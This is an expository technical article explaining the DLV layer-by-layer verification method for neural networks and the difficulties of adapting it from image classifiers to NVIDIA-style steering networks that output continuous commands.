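# Layer-by-layer search for verifying neural networks that output steering and other continuous commands

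## Steering networks and what it means to verify one

Verifying a neural network means establishing that the trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Layer-by-layer search is one verification method. It starts from a single input, such as a photograph, and looks for a small change that would make the network's answer wrong, first among the values in an early layer and then in deeper layers. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method in a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification), for networks that sort images into classes. A network that steers a car instead outputs a number on a continuous scale, which changes both what counts as an error and what a verdict of "safe" means.

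### NVIDIA's driving network

The usual example of a steering network is from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network to turn the picture from one forward-facing camera directly into a steering command. "End to end" means that no separate program finds lane markings or plans a path. The network outputs 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, because the radius is infinite when driving straight, whereas 1/*r* passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive). This output is commonly called the "steering angle", although it is not strictly an angle. The difference is harmless for most purposes of verification because the network outputs one real number either way.

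The network is feed-forward, meaning that values pass through its layers in a fixed order and never loop back. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number by taking a weighted sum of values from the layer before, adding a constant and applying a simple non-linear function. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and constant 0.1. If it receives 0.8 and 0.3, it computes 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2 and passes on 0.2. If the second value rises to 0.6, the sum falls to −0.1 and the neuron passes on zero. Training sets the weights and constants, and they stay fixed afterwards.

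The values of all the neurons in one layer, for a given input, form that layer's activation. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, if φₖ is the function that layer *k* applies to the output of layer *k* − 1, then the activation of input *x* in layer *k* is

αₓ,ₖ = φₖ(φₖ₋₁(… φ₁(*x*) …)),

and αₓ,₀ is the input itself. An activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. That is the picture to keep in mind for everything that follows, since a search inside a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) is a search among such points.

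NVIDIA's network has nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer reuses its weights by sliding the same small filter across the whole image, so the network has about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 parameters. The designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as a controller, but Bojarski and colleagues concede that the two jobs can't be cleanly separated in a network trained end to end. Nobody assigned meanings to the neurons in the middle of the network, so a verifier that works there deals with quantities for which no human can directly say which changes are harmless.

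Training used about 72 hours of human driving and adjusted the weights to minimise the mean squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the system steered the car about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. This is a respectable result for the roads the car drove on, but it does not show how the network would respond to a slightly different image of the same road. The paper's closing section lists methods "to verify the robustness" of the network among the remaining work.

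### A number in place of a label

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe classification as learning boundaries that group inputs by label, and regression as learning a real-valued output for each input. A classifier typically has one output neuron per class and picks the class whose neuron has the largest value. When an image is altered slightly, the classifier's answer either stays the same or changes, so a verifier can test whether it changes.

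The same test is useless for a regression output. Brightening a few pixels may move the command from 0.0200 to 0.0201, which changes the turning radius from 50 metres to 49.75, a difference no passenger would notice. A verifier that required exact equality would reject almost every steering network on almost every image. It needs a criterion for which changes matter, and this is hard to define because a steering command has no single correct value to measure against.

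Wu, Lv and colleagues (2021), who extended DLV to steering in *SDLV*, give this as their main reason for not applying DLV unchanged. They point to DeepTest, a 2018 testing tool that alters driving images (with fog, rain, blur or rotation, for instance) and flags suspicious steering. In two of the cases they reproduce, DeepTest reported an error although the flagged command was safe and would have taken the car along a slightly different line down the same road.

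The training labels are loose in the same way. To teach the network to recover from a bad position, Bojarski and colleagues added images that show the car off-centre or at an angle to the road, and labelled each with a command that would bring the car back to the desired position and orientation in two seconds. Two seconds is a convention, and choosing three would have taught the network gentler commands that are equally safe on many roads. Human driving is not a precise standard either. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the drivers who collected the data strayed from the lane centre with a standard deviation of typically 20 centimetres.

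The 2020 paper also points out that a steering angle alone does not determine the car's path, which depends as well on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. An angle that is safe for one car may therefore not be safe for another. Partly for this reason, NVIDIA abandoned the steering output. Later versions of the network, by then named PilotNet, produce a desired trajectory that a separate controller follows. When Wu and colleagues tested their tool in 2021, they used the single-command design from 2016, which NVIDIA had replaced by 2020.

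Each image has a set of acceptable commands, but nobody has written these sets down. Verifiers commonly use a tolerance instead, which is the largest deviation from some reference value that still counts as safe.

### Testing, searching and proving

Classifiers face a version of the same difficulty. As Huang and colleagues note, image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, since the ideal is agreement with human perception and no formula captures that. Their way round it is to ask a smaller question. Take one image *x* and a region around it, for example all images within some distance *d*:

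η = { *z* : ‖*z* − *x*‖ ≤ *d* }.

The double bars stand for a measure of distance between images, such as Euclidean distance. The user chooses *d* small enough that a person would treat every image in the region η alike. A classifier *f* is locally robust at *x* if *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every *z* in η. For a steering network, *f*(*z*) must instead lie in a set *S* of acceptable commands for every *z* in η. A counterexample is an image *z* in η for which *f*(*z*) lies outside *S*. Researchers also call it an adversarial example, although a change in the light may be enough to produce one without an adversary.

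Local robustness is a limited property. If the test is agreement with the network's own answer at *x*, a network that steers into a ditch at *x* and at every nearby image counts as robust there. The result covers only one image and its surroundings. The decomposition.al blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, written soon after DLV appeared, called this "a pretty big limitation". The check also assumes that every image in the region should be treated the same way.

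One way to investigate such a property is testing, which means choosing inputs, running the network and inspecting the results. DeepTest did this with nine kinds of image transformation and found thousands of erroneous steering behaviours, so testing is worth doing. But a passed test is evidence only about the inputs tested, and a region contains too many images to test them all. If only 100 pixel values can vary, and each can take just three levels, there are already 3¹⁰⁰ images, or roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷. Testing them all at the NVIDIA system's 30 frames per second would take more than 10³⁸ years.

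Unlike testing, searching for a counterexample uses information about the network to decide where to look next. If the search finds one, this settles the question, because anyone can run the network on that image and see the bad command. If the search finds none, there may be no counterexample, or the search may have missed it.

A proof has to cover every point of the region, including points that no program checks individually. It can do this by reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once, or by searching in a way that cannot miss a counterexample. DLV's developers aimed for the second kind of proof, with a search designed so that, under stated conditions, finding no counterexample proves that none exists.

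A verifier is sound if it reports "safe" only when the property holds everywhere in the region. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof or a true counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier can be trusted when it reports "safe", but it will sometimes have to answer "don't know". A program that reports "safe" after trying a million random images is unsound, even if it is rarely wrong. For a car, unsoundness is worse than incompleteness, because a false assurance gives the engineers no reason to look further.

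### From three hidden neurons to deep image classifiers

Verification of neural networks began with regression. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella checked a network that predicts one coordinate of the tip of an industrial robot arm from the angles of its six joints. The network had a single hidden layer of three neurons and was trained on 141 examples. In all of those examples the coordinate lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, which Pulina and Tacchella considered the safe range. They asked whether the network's output would stay within given bounds [*l*, *h*] for every possible input, not just for inputs near some example.

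Pulina and Tacchella's method replaces the network with a coarser, simpler one. The hidden neurons use the logistic function σ, a smooth S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4. Over any stretch of length *p*, σ therefore rises by at most *p*/4, so a row of boxes of width *p* and height *p*/4 can enclose the curve. The coarse network uses these boxes to compute with intervals instead of numbers, and its output interval always contains every value the real network could produce. They passed the resulting constraints to HySAT, a solver that decides whether a combination of logical and arithmetic conditions can be satisfied. If HySAT finds no way for the coarse network to leave the bounds, the real network cannot leave them either. If HySAT does find a way, the program runs that input through the real network. If the real network also leaves the bounds, the violation is real and the program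 stops. Otherwise the coarseness has produced a spurious counterexample, and the program shrinks the boxes and tries again. Each round is sound but not complete, and the refinement is meant to compensate for the incompleteness.

The network failed at the bounds its designers wanted, ±0.35 metres, because the program found joint angles that pushed the output outside them. The tightest bounds the program could certify were ±0.575 metres, about 64% wider. Yet the network was good by the ordinary statistical measure, with an estimated root mean square error of 0.024 metres on examples withheld from training. Its small average error did not rule out individual bad answers, which is a strong argument for verifying networks. Pulina and Tacchella also found that automatically retraining the network on the spurious counterexamples tightened the certified bounds to ±0.45 metres.

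Even at this size, greater precision made solving much slower. For the easy bounds of ±0.65 metres, the solver needed 0.13 seconds with boxes of width 0.5, about 30 seconds with boxes of width 0.05, and about 27 hours with boxes of width 0.005.

Verifying that a network's outputs stay in a fixed range may also not be worth the effort. decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) objected that a line of code can clamp the outputs to that range. The objection seems right, and it is stronger for steering, because full left lock is within any steering system's permitted range but is dangerous on a straight road. A useful property has to relate the command to the image, as local robustness does. The same post cited a follow-up paper by Pulina and Tacchella on "local safety", apparently a requirement that inputs close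 to a training example produce outputs close to that example's.

DLV appeared in 2016, within months of NVIDIA's paper, and Huang and colleagues name end-to-end controllers for self-driving cars among the applications that worried them. Pulina and Tacchella had encoded the entire network as one set of constraints, but DLV takes one layer at a time. Huang and colleagues ran it on much larger networks, including a digit classifier with 600,810 parameters and VGG16, an image classifier with more than 138 million. The region DLV checks can be small even when the network is large. In one VGG16 experiment, it reported a street sign safe after considering changes to 20,000 of a layer's 3,211,264 dimensions, well under 1%.

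All the networks in those experiments were classifiers. Huang and colleagues wrote that their techniques could be generalised to other settings, but their published theory compares the class of an altered image with the class of the original, and a steering network does not output classes.

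## Searching a region within one layer

DLV runs the same kind of search in every layer. Huang and colleagues defined the search for classifiers, and that version is easier to follow, so it is described here before being adapted to steering. Suppose the search is at layer *k*, where the input *x* has the activation αₓ,ₖ. The network is safe for *x* in a region ηₖ around this activation if every activation in the region leads to the same class as *x*. This is local robustness with the small changes made inside the network (or to the image itself, if *k* = 0). The region contains infinitely many points, so the search must determine whether the region is safe by checking only finitely many of them.

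### The region as a box

DLV's region is a box with the activation at its centre. The program picks some of the layer's neurons, each of which is one dimension of the box, and lets their values vary. All the other neurons keep the values they have for *x*. If αₓ,ₖ(*p*) is the value of a chosen neuron *p*, then that neuron may take any value in the interval

[αₓ,ₖ(*p*) − *s*ₚ*m*ₚ, αₓ,ₖ(*p*) + *s*ₚ*m*ₚ].

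Here *s*ₚ is the span, the length of one step of the search, and *m*ₚ is the number of spans between the centre and the edge of the box. In the starting layer, the user sets one value of each for all the chosen neurons. Huang and colleagues set both to 1 for all the networks in their experiments, so their starting boxes extended one step in each direction.

The user also decides how many neurons to vary, and DLV picks those whose values lie furthest from the layer's average. For example, suppose a layer has six neurons with the values 0.2, 3.0, 0.4, 0.0, 2.1 and 0.3. Their distances from the average of 1.0 are 0.8, 2.0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.7. If the user chooses to vary two neurons, DLV picks those with the values 3.0 and 2.1. With a span of 0.5 and two spans on each side of each value, the region is the square [2.0, 4.0] × [1.1, 3.1].

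The reason for this choice is an intuition. Huang and colleagues regard extreme activations as more explicit knowledge about the image, so changing them should be more likely to change the class. They also tried choosing neurons by derivatives, which measure how strongly a neuron influences later layers, and found this less effective in their experiments. Either way, the rule is designed to find counterexamples quickly. It is a weaker basis for a verdict of "safe", because a neuron with an unremarkable value can still have a large effect on the output, and the search never touches the neurons it did not pick. (In deeper layers the choice also depends on the neurons picked in the layer before.)

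The theory assumes that a person would want the same class throughout ηₖ, just as it does for a region of images, but nobody can check this by looking at a box in a hidden layer. In *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, a talk on this line of work, Kwiatkowska (2018) listed defining meaningful regions and manipulations as the main challenge.

### Manipulations that surround a point

A manipulation is one step of the search. In principle it can be any operation on an activation that ought to leave the class unchanged, and Huang and colleagues suggest scratches, bad camera angles and weather as examples. The manipulations that DLV generates automatically are simpler. Each one assigns a direction *d*(*p*) to every chosen neuron, which is −1, 0 or +1, and changes that neuron's value by

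*d*(*p*) · *s*ₚ.

Every chosen neuron therefore goes down by one span, stays where it is or goes up by one span, and at least one has to move. With *n* chosen neurons there are 3ⁿ − 1 such manipulations. Two neurons give 8, which correspond to the four straight and four diagonal moves of a king on a chessboard. Five neurons give 242.

The start and end of a manipulation are opposite corners of a box, which Huang and colleagues call its hyper-rectangle. In two dimensions, the box is a rectangle for a diagonal move and a line segment for a move along one axis. The search visits only the corners of these boxes but is meant to support a conclusion about every point inside them.

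A set of manipulations is valid at a point if the point lies strictly inside the area that their boxes cover together. The four diagonal moves are valid because their boxes meet at the starting point and surround it. A set containing only moves up and to the right is not valid, because the starting point is at the corner of the covered area and the search would never explore below it or to its left.

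### Ladders and 0-variation

Starting from αₓ,ₖ, the search applies one manipulation after another, producing a chain of activations called a ladder. A ladder stays in the region, visits no activation twice and ends at a point from which the next step leaves the region. In the invented example above, one ladder goes from (3.0, 2.1) to (3.5, 2.1), then to (4.0, 2.6). It can end there because another step to the right would take the first neuron to 4.5, outside the box.

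One ladder leaves most of the region unexplored, so Huang and colleagues require two properties of the set of ladders as a whole:

- The set is *complete* if, whenever some ladder reaches an activation, every manipulation that is valid there continues one of the ladders. The ladders then form a tree, with αₓ,ₖ at the root and a branch for every possible step.
- The set is *covering* if the boxes of all these manipulations together contain the whole region.

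In the example, the steps lead to a grid of 5 × 5 = 25 points. The boxes of the diagonal steps are the 16 small squares between these points, and together they cover the whole region. Huang and colleagues use this property to distinguish their search from earlier attacks on classifiers, such as the fast gradient sign method, which shifts all the pixels at once in the directions that most increase the network's error. Repeating such steps produces a single chain of points, which may well include a counterexample but cannot cover a region.

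Next, the search counts changes of class along each ladder. Let diff(α, β) be 0 if the activations α and β lead to the same class, and 1 if they do not. The total variation of the region is the largest number of class changes on any one ladder:

*V* = sup Σₜ diff(αₜ, αₜ₊₁),

where the sum adds up the steps of one ladder and "sup" takes the largest such sum over all ladders. A ladder whose points have the classes stop sign, stop sign, speed limit and stop sign contributes 2. The name comes from calculus, where the total variation of a function measures how much it rises and falls altogether.

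Verification only requires knowing whether *V* is zero, a property Huang and colleagues call 0-variation. Every ladder starts at αₓ,ₖ, so if *V* = 0, every activation on every ladder has the class of *x*. The exact count is unnecessary once a change has appeared, so *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that reimplements a number of verifiers, replaces the count with a check for whether any such change exists.

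The search uses classes only when it compares two outputs. The construction of the box, the steps and the ladders does not depend on classes, so the method looked adaptable to networks that output a number.

### What the two theorems give a user

Huang and colleagues call a network safe with respect to a set of manipulations if the region has 0-variation for a complete and covering set of ladders. The search can check this property. Two theorems connect it to the safety a user wants, which covers the whole region, including the points between the steps.

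**Theorem 1.** *If the network is safe for x in the region ηₖ, then it is safe with respect to every set of manipulations.*

This follows almost immediately, since every point on the ladders lies in the region. The contrapositive is more useful, because it shows that the region is not safe if any ladder contains a class change. A user can therefore believe a reported class change in the layer, whatever the size or quality of the steps. If the layer is hidden, DLV still has to find an image that produces the activation where the class changes.

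**Theorem 2.** *If the network is safe with respect to a set of manipulations, and these manipulations are minimal, then it is safe for x in the whole region ηₖ.*

A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into finer steps that reach an intermediate point whose class differs from the classes at both ends. Suppose a manipulation changes a neuron's value from 3.0 to 3.5, both ends have the class "stop sign", and values between 3.2 and 3.3 give "speed limit". This manipulation is not minimal, and a search that checked only its ends would miss the "speed limit" class. A minimal manipulation may still cross from one class to another, but the search can detect this because the two ends have different classes.

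The reasoning behind the theorem can be reconstructed as follows. Any activation *z* in the region lies in the box of some manipulation, because the ladders are covering. The search found no class change, so both ends of that manipulation have the class of *x*. If *z* had a different class from both ends, the manipulation would not be minimal. So *z* also has the class of *x*, even if the search never visited it.

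This is a strong result for a search, because a finite number of checks settles the question for infinitely many points. It depends entirely on minimality, though, as a two-dimensional example from Huang and colleagues shows. A small network decides whether a point lies above or below a curve. The input is (3.59, 1.11), the region extends by 1.0 in each direction, and the span is also 1.0. The search therefore visits the input and eight points around it, such as (4.59, 1.11) and (2.59, 0.11), and the network puts all nine in the same class. By definition, the network is safe with respect to these manipulations, even though the region contains points of the other class that the grid misses.

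If DLV searches a layer and finds no counterexample, its verdict is "safe with respect to the region and the manipulations". This is weaker than "safe in the region", which needs Theorem 2. Minimal steps exist in the input layer. Each pixel value of a digital image is a whole number from 0 to 255, so no image lies between two that differ by one unit in one pixel. Huang and colleagues describe an exhaustive search in unit steps as possible but impractical. A hidden layer has no such obvious smallest step.

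Papers use "sound" and "complete" differently here, which can hide how much depends on the manipulations being minimal. Huang and colleagues call DLV, their layer-by-layer analysis, sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* reverses the terms, calling DLV always complete, and sound when the search tree is minimal. The mathematics is the same in both, but the second usage is right because soundness concerns the verdict "safe". Without minimal manipulations, DLV is a method for finding counterexamples.

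### Splitting the region into features

Even a finite search is impractical if it has to combine the possible values of hundreds of neurons. DLV therefore divides the chosen neurons into small groups, called features, and searches each group separately. Each feature defines a slice of the region in which its neurons can take any value in their intervals, while the remaining neurons stay fixed at their values in one particular activation. Each chosen neuron belongs to exactly one feature. Huang and colleagues used features of five neurons in their experiments on images.

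Dividing the neurons into features greatly reduces the number of grid points to check. Ten neurons with one span on each side give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points. Divided into two features of five neurons, they give 3⁵ = 243 points per feature, or at most 486 in total. In general, the division replaces one search that is exponential in the total number of neurons with several searches, each exponential only in the number of neurons in its own feature.

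DLV then checks that each feature has 0-variation and that one representative point in each feature has the same class as *x*. The second check is necessary because a slice that does not pass through αₓ,ₖ could lie entirely within another class. It would then have no class changes, but every point in it would be a counterexample.

All of this assumes that features are independent, so that the program can change them one at a time and in any order. That assumption can fail. In another invented example, two neurons *a* and *b* both have the value 0 for the input, the span is 1, and the class changes when *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5. A search over both neurons together visits (1, 1), where the sum is 2, and finds the counterexample. If each neuron is instead its own feature, and both slices pass through the starting point, the search visits (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the sum is never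 more than 1, and reports no class change.

Huang and colleagues support the assumption by describing natural images as made up of features, such as the red frame of a street sign, that each vary along only a few dimensions and that a classifier must disentangle. But DLV searches groups of neurons picked by a heuristic, and five such neurons may not correspond to anything like a red frame, even if the description is reasonable for street signs. Since each neuron in the next layer adds up values from many neurons in this one, we should expect combinations like *a* + *b*. The assumption makes the search feasible, but Theorem 2 covers a search that relies on it only if the features really are independent.

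*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* presents a simplified version of DLV that takes the splitting to its limit by varying one neuron at a time. A layer with *n* neurons therefore has only 2*n* ladders, one up and one down for each neuron. In two dimensions, the tree has four branches and never visits a diagonal point. The survey does not count an unsuccessful search of this tree as evidence of safety, so its implementation reports that the property holds only if a separate calculation, which bounds everything the network can output for the region, has proved it. This makes the implementation sound but not complete.

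### One path or many

The search can partly make up for the splitting by keeping earlier changes when it moves to the next feature. In the example with *a* and *b*, a search that leaves *a* at 1 before it varies *b* reaches (1, 1). The result then depends on which changes the search keeps and the order of the features. DLV offers two ways to handle the order.

Single-path search follows one order fixed in advance, starting with the most prominent features. It makes changes in that order until the class changes or it reaches the user's limit on the number of neurons. This is quick, and Huang and colleagues found that it was often enough to produce a counterexample. But if it finds none, it has tried only one of many possible sequences.

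Multi-path search is meant to try every order. It takes longer, but can find counterexamples closer to the original image, since another order may need fewer changes. Any realistic layer has too many orders to try them all. For example, 150 neurons in features of five make 30 features, which have 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² possible orders. DLV therefore samples the orders by Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring trees too large to visit in full.

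Kwiatkowska explained the steps of this method for a later tool from the same group, which searches for counterexamples in images. The root of the search tree is the original image, and each child is its parent image with one more manipulation.

1. *Selection.* Starting from the root, the program follows the branches that its current strategy favours.
2. *Expansion.* When it comes to a manipulation it has not tried before, it adds the resulting image to the tree.
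3. *Simulation.* From there it keeps applying manipulations until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, without storing the images along the way.
4. *Backpropagation.* It calculates a reward, which is higher for a counterexample closer to the original, and passes it back up the tree so that later rounds favour the more promising branches.

Huang and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to converge with infinite sampling. A finite run covers only a well-directed sample of the paths, so a run that stops after an hour without finding anything may have missed something.

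More recent work uses the same kind of tree search in a way that can end in a proof. In ABONN, a verifier that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, presented, each node of the tree is a smaller verification problem covering a whole set of inputs, whereas each node in DLV's tree is a single point. An approximate verifier first tries to prove the property for all the inputs at once. If it fails without finding a true counterexample, ABONN splits the problem in two, according to whether the input to one particular ReLU neuron is positive or negative, and tries again on each half. To decide where to go next, it chooses the half with the larger value of

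*R* + *c*√(2 ln *T* / *T*′).

*R* scores how likely that half is to contain a counterexample. It increases with the number of splits so far and with how badly the approximate verifier's bound violates the property. *T* is the number of problems already in the tree from the current one down, and *T*′ is the number in the half under consideration. The square root is therefore larger for a half that the search has explored less, and the constant *c* sets how much weight this gets relative to *R*.

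Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 verification problems for image classifiers and measured speedups over existing verifiers of up to 15.2 times on handwritten digits and up to 24.7 times on small colour photographs. The order of the search helps most when a counterexample exists, because ABONN can stop as soon as it finds one. If there is none, ABONN has to work through all the remaining sub-problems, but doing so proves the property for every input in the region, with no condition on the size of a step.

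## Carrying the search from one layer to the next

A search within one layer can miss a class change that falls between its steps. Finer steps would help, but Huang and colleagues consider it generally intractable to determine whether a given set of manipulations is minimal. DLV partly addresses this by repeating the search in the next layer, with a region that accounts for the previous one and steps that are at least as fine. Deeper layers may also be better places to search, because deep networks seem to transform images gradually into a form in which a linear rule can separate the classes. A late activation should therefore carry more explicit information about the class than the pixels do.

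### The algorithm

DLV's main procedure, Algorithm 1, takes a network, an input *x* and a starting layer *l*, which may be the image itself (*l* = 0) or a hidden layer. Beginning with *k* = *l*, it repeats four steps:

1. *Fix a region.* In the starting layer, ηₖ follows from the user's settings. In every later layer, ηₖ must be large enough to account for every activation in ηₖ₋₁.
2. *Fix the manipulations.* In every later layer, they must be able to reproduce each manipulation of layer *k* − 1, in one step or several.
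3. *Check.* DLV searches the ladders in ηₖ for a class change.
4. *Report or go deeper.* If there is a class change, DLV reports a counterexample. If there is none, it reports that the network is safe at *x* with respect to this region and these manipulations, then starts again at step 1 in layer *k* + 1.

The run ends when DLV finds a counterexample, reaches a preset layer or runs out of time. Only the check in step 3 uses classes. Steps 1 and 2 depend on the layers' arithmetic, which is the same whether the network outputs a class or a steering angle.

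### The backward map and the covering condition

The function φₖ maps an activation in layer *k* − 1 to layer *k*. To relate the two regions, DLV also needs a map ψₖ in the opposite direction, which Huang and colleagues take to be the inverse of φₖ. A ReLU layer has no ordinary inverse, because different activations can produce the same result. ψₖ is therefore best understood as returning a pre-image, the set of all activations in layer *k* − 1 that lead to a given one in layer *k*.

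Suppose each layer has one neuron. The neuron in layer *k* − 1 has value *a*, and the neuron in layer *k* computes *b* = ReLU(2*a* − 1). Then *b* = 3 can only come from *a* = 2, but *b* = 0 can come from any *a* up to 0.5.

The regions must satisfy the covering condition

ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ),

which requires every activation in the shallower region to lead into the deeper one. Suppose the input *x* gives *a* = 2 and the region in layer *k* − 1 is [1, 3]. These values of *a* produce values of *b* from 1 to 5. A region of [2, 4] in layer *k* would be too small, since its pre-image is only [1.5, 2.5]. The region [1, 5] is just large enough.

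If the condition holds and the network is safe throughout ηₖ, it is also safe throughout ηₖ₋₁. Every activation in ηₖ₋₁ leads to one in ηₖ, which the remaining layers assign to the class of *x*. The same argument applies at each earlier layer, so proving that a deep region is safe can, in principle, prove that a region of images is safe.

DLV constructs the deeper region from the neurons it has already chosen. For each chosen neuron in layer *k* − 1, it picks the neuron furthest from layer *k*'s average among those in layer *k* that receive the chosen neuron's value. If two chosen neurons lead to the same pick, the deeper region has fewer dimensions. DLV then enlarges the box until it satisfies the covering condition. Huang and colleagues state that a large enough region always exists, though this is doubtful if all unselected neurons must keep their original values.

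The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* avoids this difficulty in its version of DLV by working forwards, using interval arithmetic to compute a range for every neuron in the next layer. The resulting box satisfies the covering condition by construction, but it can be much larger than necessary.

### Refinement by layer

The manipulations in the two layers must also be related. Suppose a manipulation in layer *k* − 1 moves an activation *y* to *y*′. In layer *k*, these two points become φₖ(*y*) and φₖ(*y*′). The manipulation is refinable in layer *k* if some sequence of valid manipulations there leads from φₖ(*y*) to exactly φₖ(*y*′). If every valid manipulation at every activation in ηₖ₋₁ is refinable in layer *k*, the manipulations of layer *k* are a refinement by layer.

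In the example, suppose the span in layer *k* − 1 is 1, so one manipulation moves *a* from 2 to 3, which moves *b* from 3 to 5. If the span in layer *k* is also 1, the same change in *b* takes two steps, from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. The intermediate value *b* = 4 corresponds to *a* = 2.5, which the earlier search never checked. If the class changes only for *a* between 2.4 and 2.6, the search in layer *k* finds a change that the search in layer *k* − 1 missed.

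The definition doesn't guarantee such an improvement, however. With a span of 2 in layer *k*, a single step from 3 to 5 would also reproduce the manipulation, and the search would learn nothing new. What refinement does guarantee is that the deeper search is no weaker:

**Theorem 3.** *If the manipulations of layer k are a refinement by layer of those of layer k − 1, and the network is safe with respect to the region and manipulations of layer k, then it is safe with respect to the region and manipulations of layer k − 1.*

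To see why, suppose some step from *y* to *y*′ in layer *k* − 1 did change the class. Then φₖ(*y*) and φₖ(*y*′) also have different classes. A sequence of manipulations in layer *k* connects them, so the class must change somewhere along that sequence, and the search in layer *k* would have detected it.

The theorem doesn't save any work, because DLV has already searched layer *k* − 1 by the time it searches layer *k*, but it does ensure that each search is at least as strict as the one before. It applies only to the points on the ladders. Proving that a whole region of images is safe requires two more conditions. The manipulations in some layer must be minimal, so that Theorem 2 establishes safety throughout that layer's region, and the covering condition must hold, so that this result carries back to the image. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes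 DLV as guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, but this is true only under these conditions.

### Refinement with precision ε

DLV does not use the exact definition, because Huang and colleagues found that it easily led to very small spans and an unacceptable amount of computation. For example, if one manipulation in layer *k* − 1 moves a neuron in layer *k* by 2 and another moves it by 0.7, a single span that reproduces both exactly can be at most 0.1. If the region extends by 2 on each side, a feature of five such neurons has 41⁵ grid points, about 116 million, compared with 3,125 for a span of 1. The weights of a trained network rarely produce such round numbers, so the span may have to be much smaller still.

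The tool therefore lets the sequence in layer *k* reach φₖ(*y*′) approximately, to a precision ε that the user sets. The box of the last manipulation must contain φₖ(*y*′), and the two ends of that manipulation must be at most ε apart. In the one-neuron example, a span of 0.8 leads from 3 to 3.8, 4.6 and 5.4. The target of 5 lies between the last two values, so the sequence is acceptable for any ε of at least 0.8.

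This makes the search feasible, but Theorem 3 no longer follows. Suppose the class changes only for *b* between 4.9 and 5.1. The search in layer *k* − 1 visits *a* = 3, which gives *b* = 5, and finds the change. The search in layer *k* visits 4.6 and 5.4 and misses it. Within a single run this does little harm, since DLV would have stopped at the earlier layer. But a deeper search is not always stricter than the one before, so a "safe" verdict in a deep layer cannot replace a search of an earlier layer that DLV skipped. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for their small two-dimensional network and to 1.0 for all the image classifiers.

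*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* replaces this procedure with a formula. A neuron's step is the largest change that a single step of any one neuron in the previous layer can cause in it, multiplied by a constant γ between 0 and 1. For example, suppose two neurons with steps of 0.2 connect to an active ReLU neuron with weights of 0.5 and −1. They can change it by 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, so with γ = 0.5 the ReLU neuron's step is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The formula takes much less computation than checking refinement, but it is a heuristic.

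### What the solver has to decide

DLV uses Z3, an SMT solver, to check the conditions on regions and manipulations. Z3 does the same kind of work as the HySAT solver in Pulina and Tacchella's method. For the covering condition, it checks whether every *y* in ηₖ₋₁ also lies in ψₖ(ηₖ). If not, DLV enlarges ηₖ and repeats the check.

The question about refinement is more complicated. For every activation *y* in ηₖ₋₁ and every manipulation δ that applies there, Z3 has to establish that there are activations *z*₀, *z*₁, …, *z*ₕ in ηₖ such that:

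- *z*₀ = φₖ(*y*);
- each *z*ₜ₊₁ results from applying a manipulation to *z*ₜ, in the same direction every time;
- φₖ(δ(*y*)) lies in the box between some *z*ₜ and *z*ₜ₊₁ that are at most ε apart.

Here *h* is the largest number of steps allowed for reproducing one manipulation. DLV adjusts *h*, the spans and the number of spans until the formula holds. Each sequence repeats a single direction, which narrows the choice considerably.

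The formula has the form "for every … there exists …", which is harder for a solver than the check for class changes within a layer, where the formula needs only "there exists" and the solver has to find just a single example. Both formulas use linear arithmetic over real numbers.

### From a hidden activation back to an image

A class change in a hidden layer matters only if some image produces the activation where it occurs. DLV looks for such an image by working backwards. Given an activation in layer *k*, it finds one in ηₖ₋₁ that leads to it, then one in ηₖ₋₂ that leads to that, and so on down to the input. For ReLU layers, which are piecewise linear, DLV uses Z3 to solve for the earlier activation. Sigmoid functions have an ordinary inverse, so DLV applies it. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small block, so DLV fills in the other values from the original image's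 activation and changes only the largest.

Once it has an image, DLV runs the network on it and reads off the class. The solver can return any image that produces the given activation in layer *k*, because all such images have the same class. The version in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* reverses the order. It first runs the remaining layers forward from the hidden activation and searches for an input only if the output is wrong, which avoids the backward calculation for most points. The search finds the input closest to the original among the permitted inputs that produce the activation.

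Some activations cannot be produced by any input. Suppose a single input *a* feeds two neurons, *b*₁ = ReLU(*a*) and *b*₂ = ReLU(2*a*), so *b*₂ is always twice *b*₁. The input *a* = 1 gives the activation (1, 2), and a manipulation that raises only the first neuron by 1 leads to (2, 2), which no input can produce. DLV correctly discards such points, because a wrong answer at (2, 2) could never occur in use.

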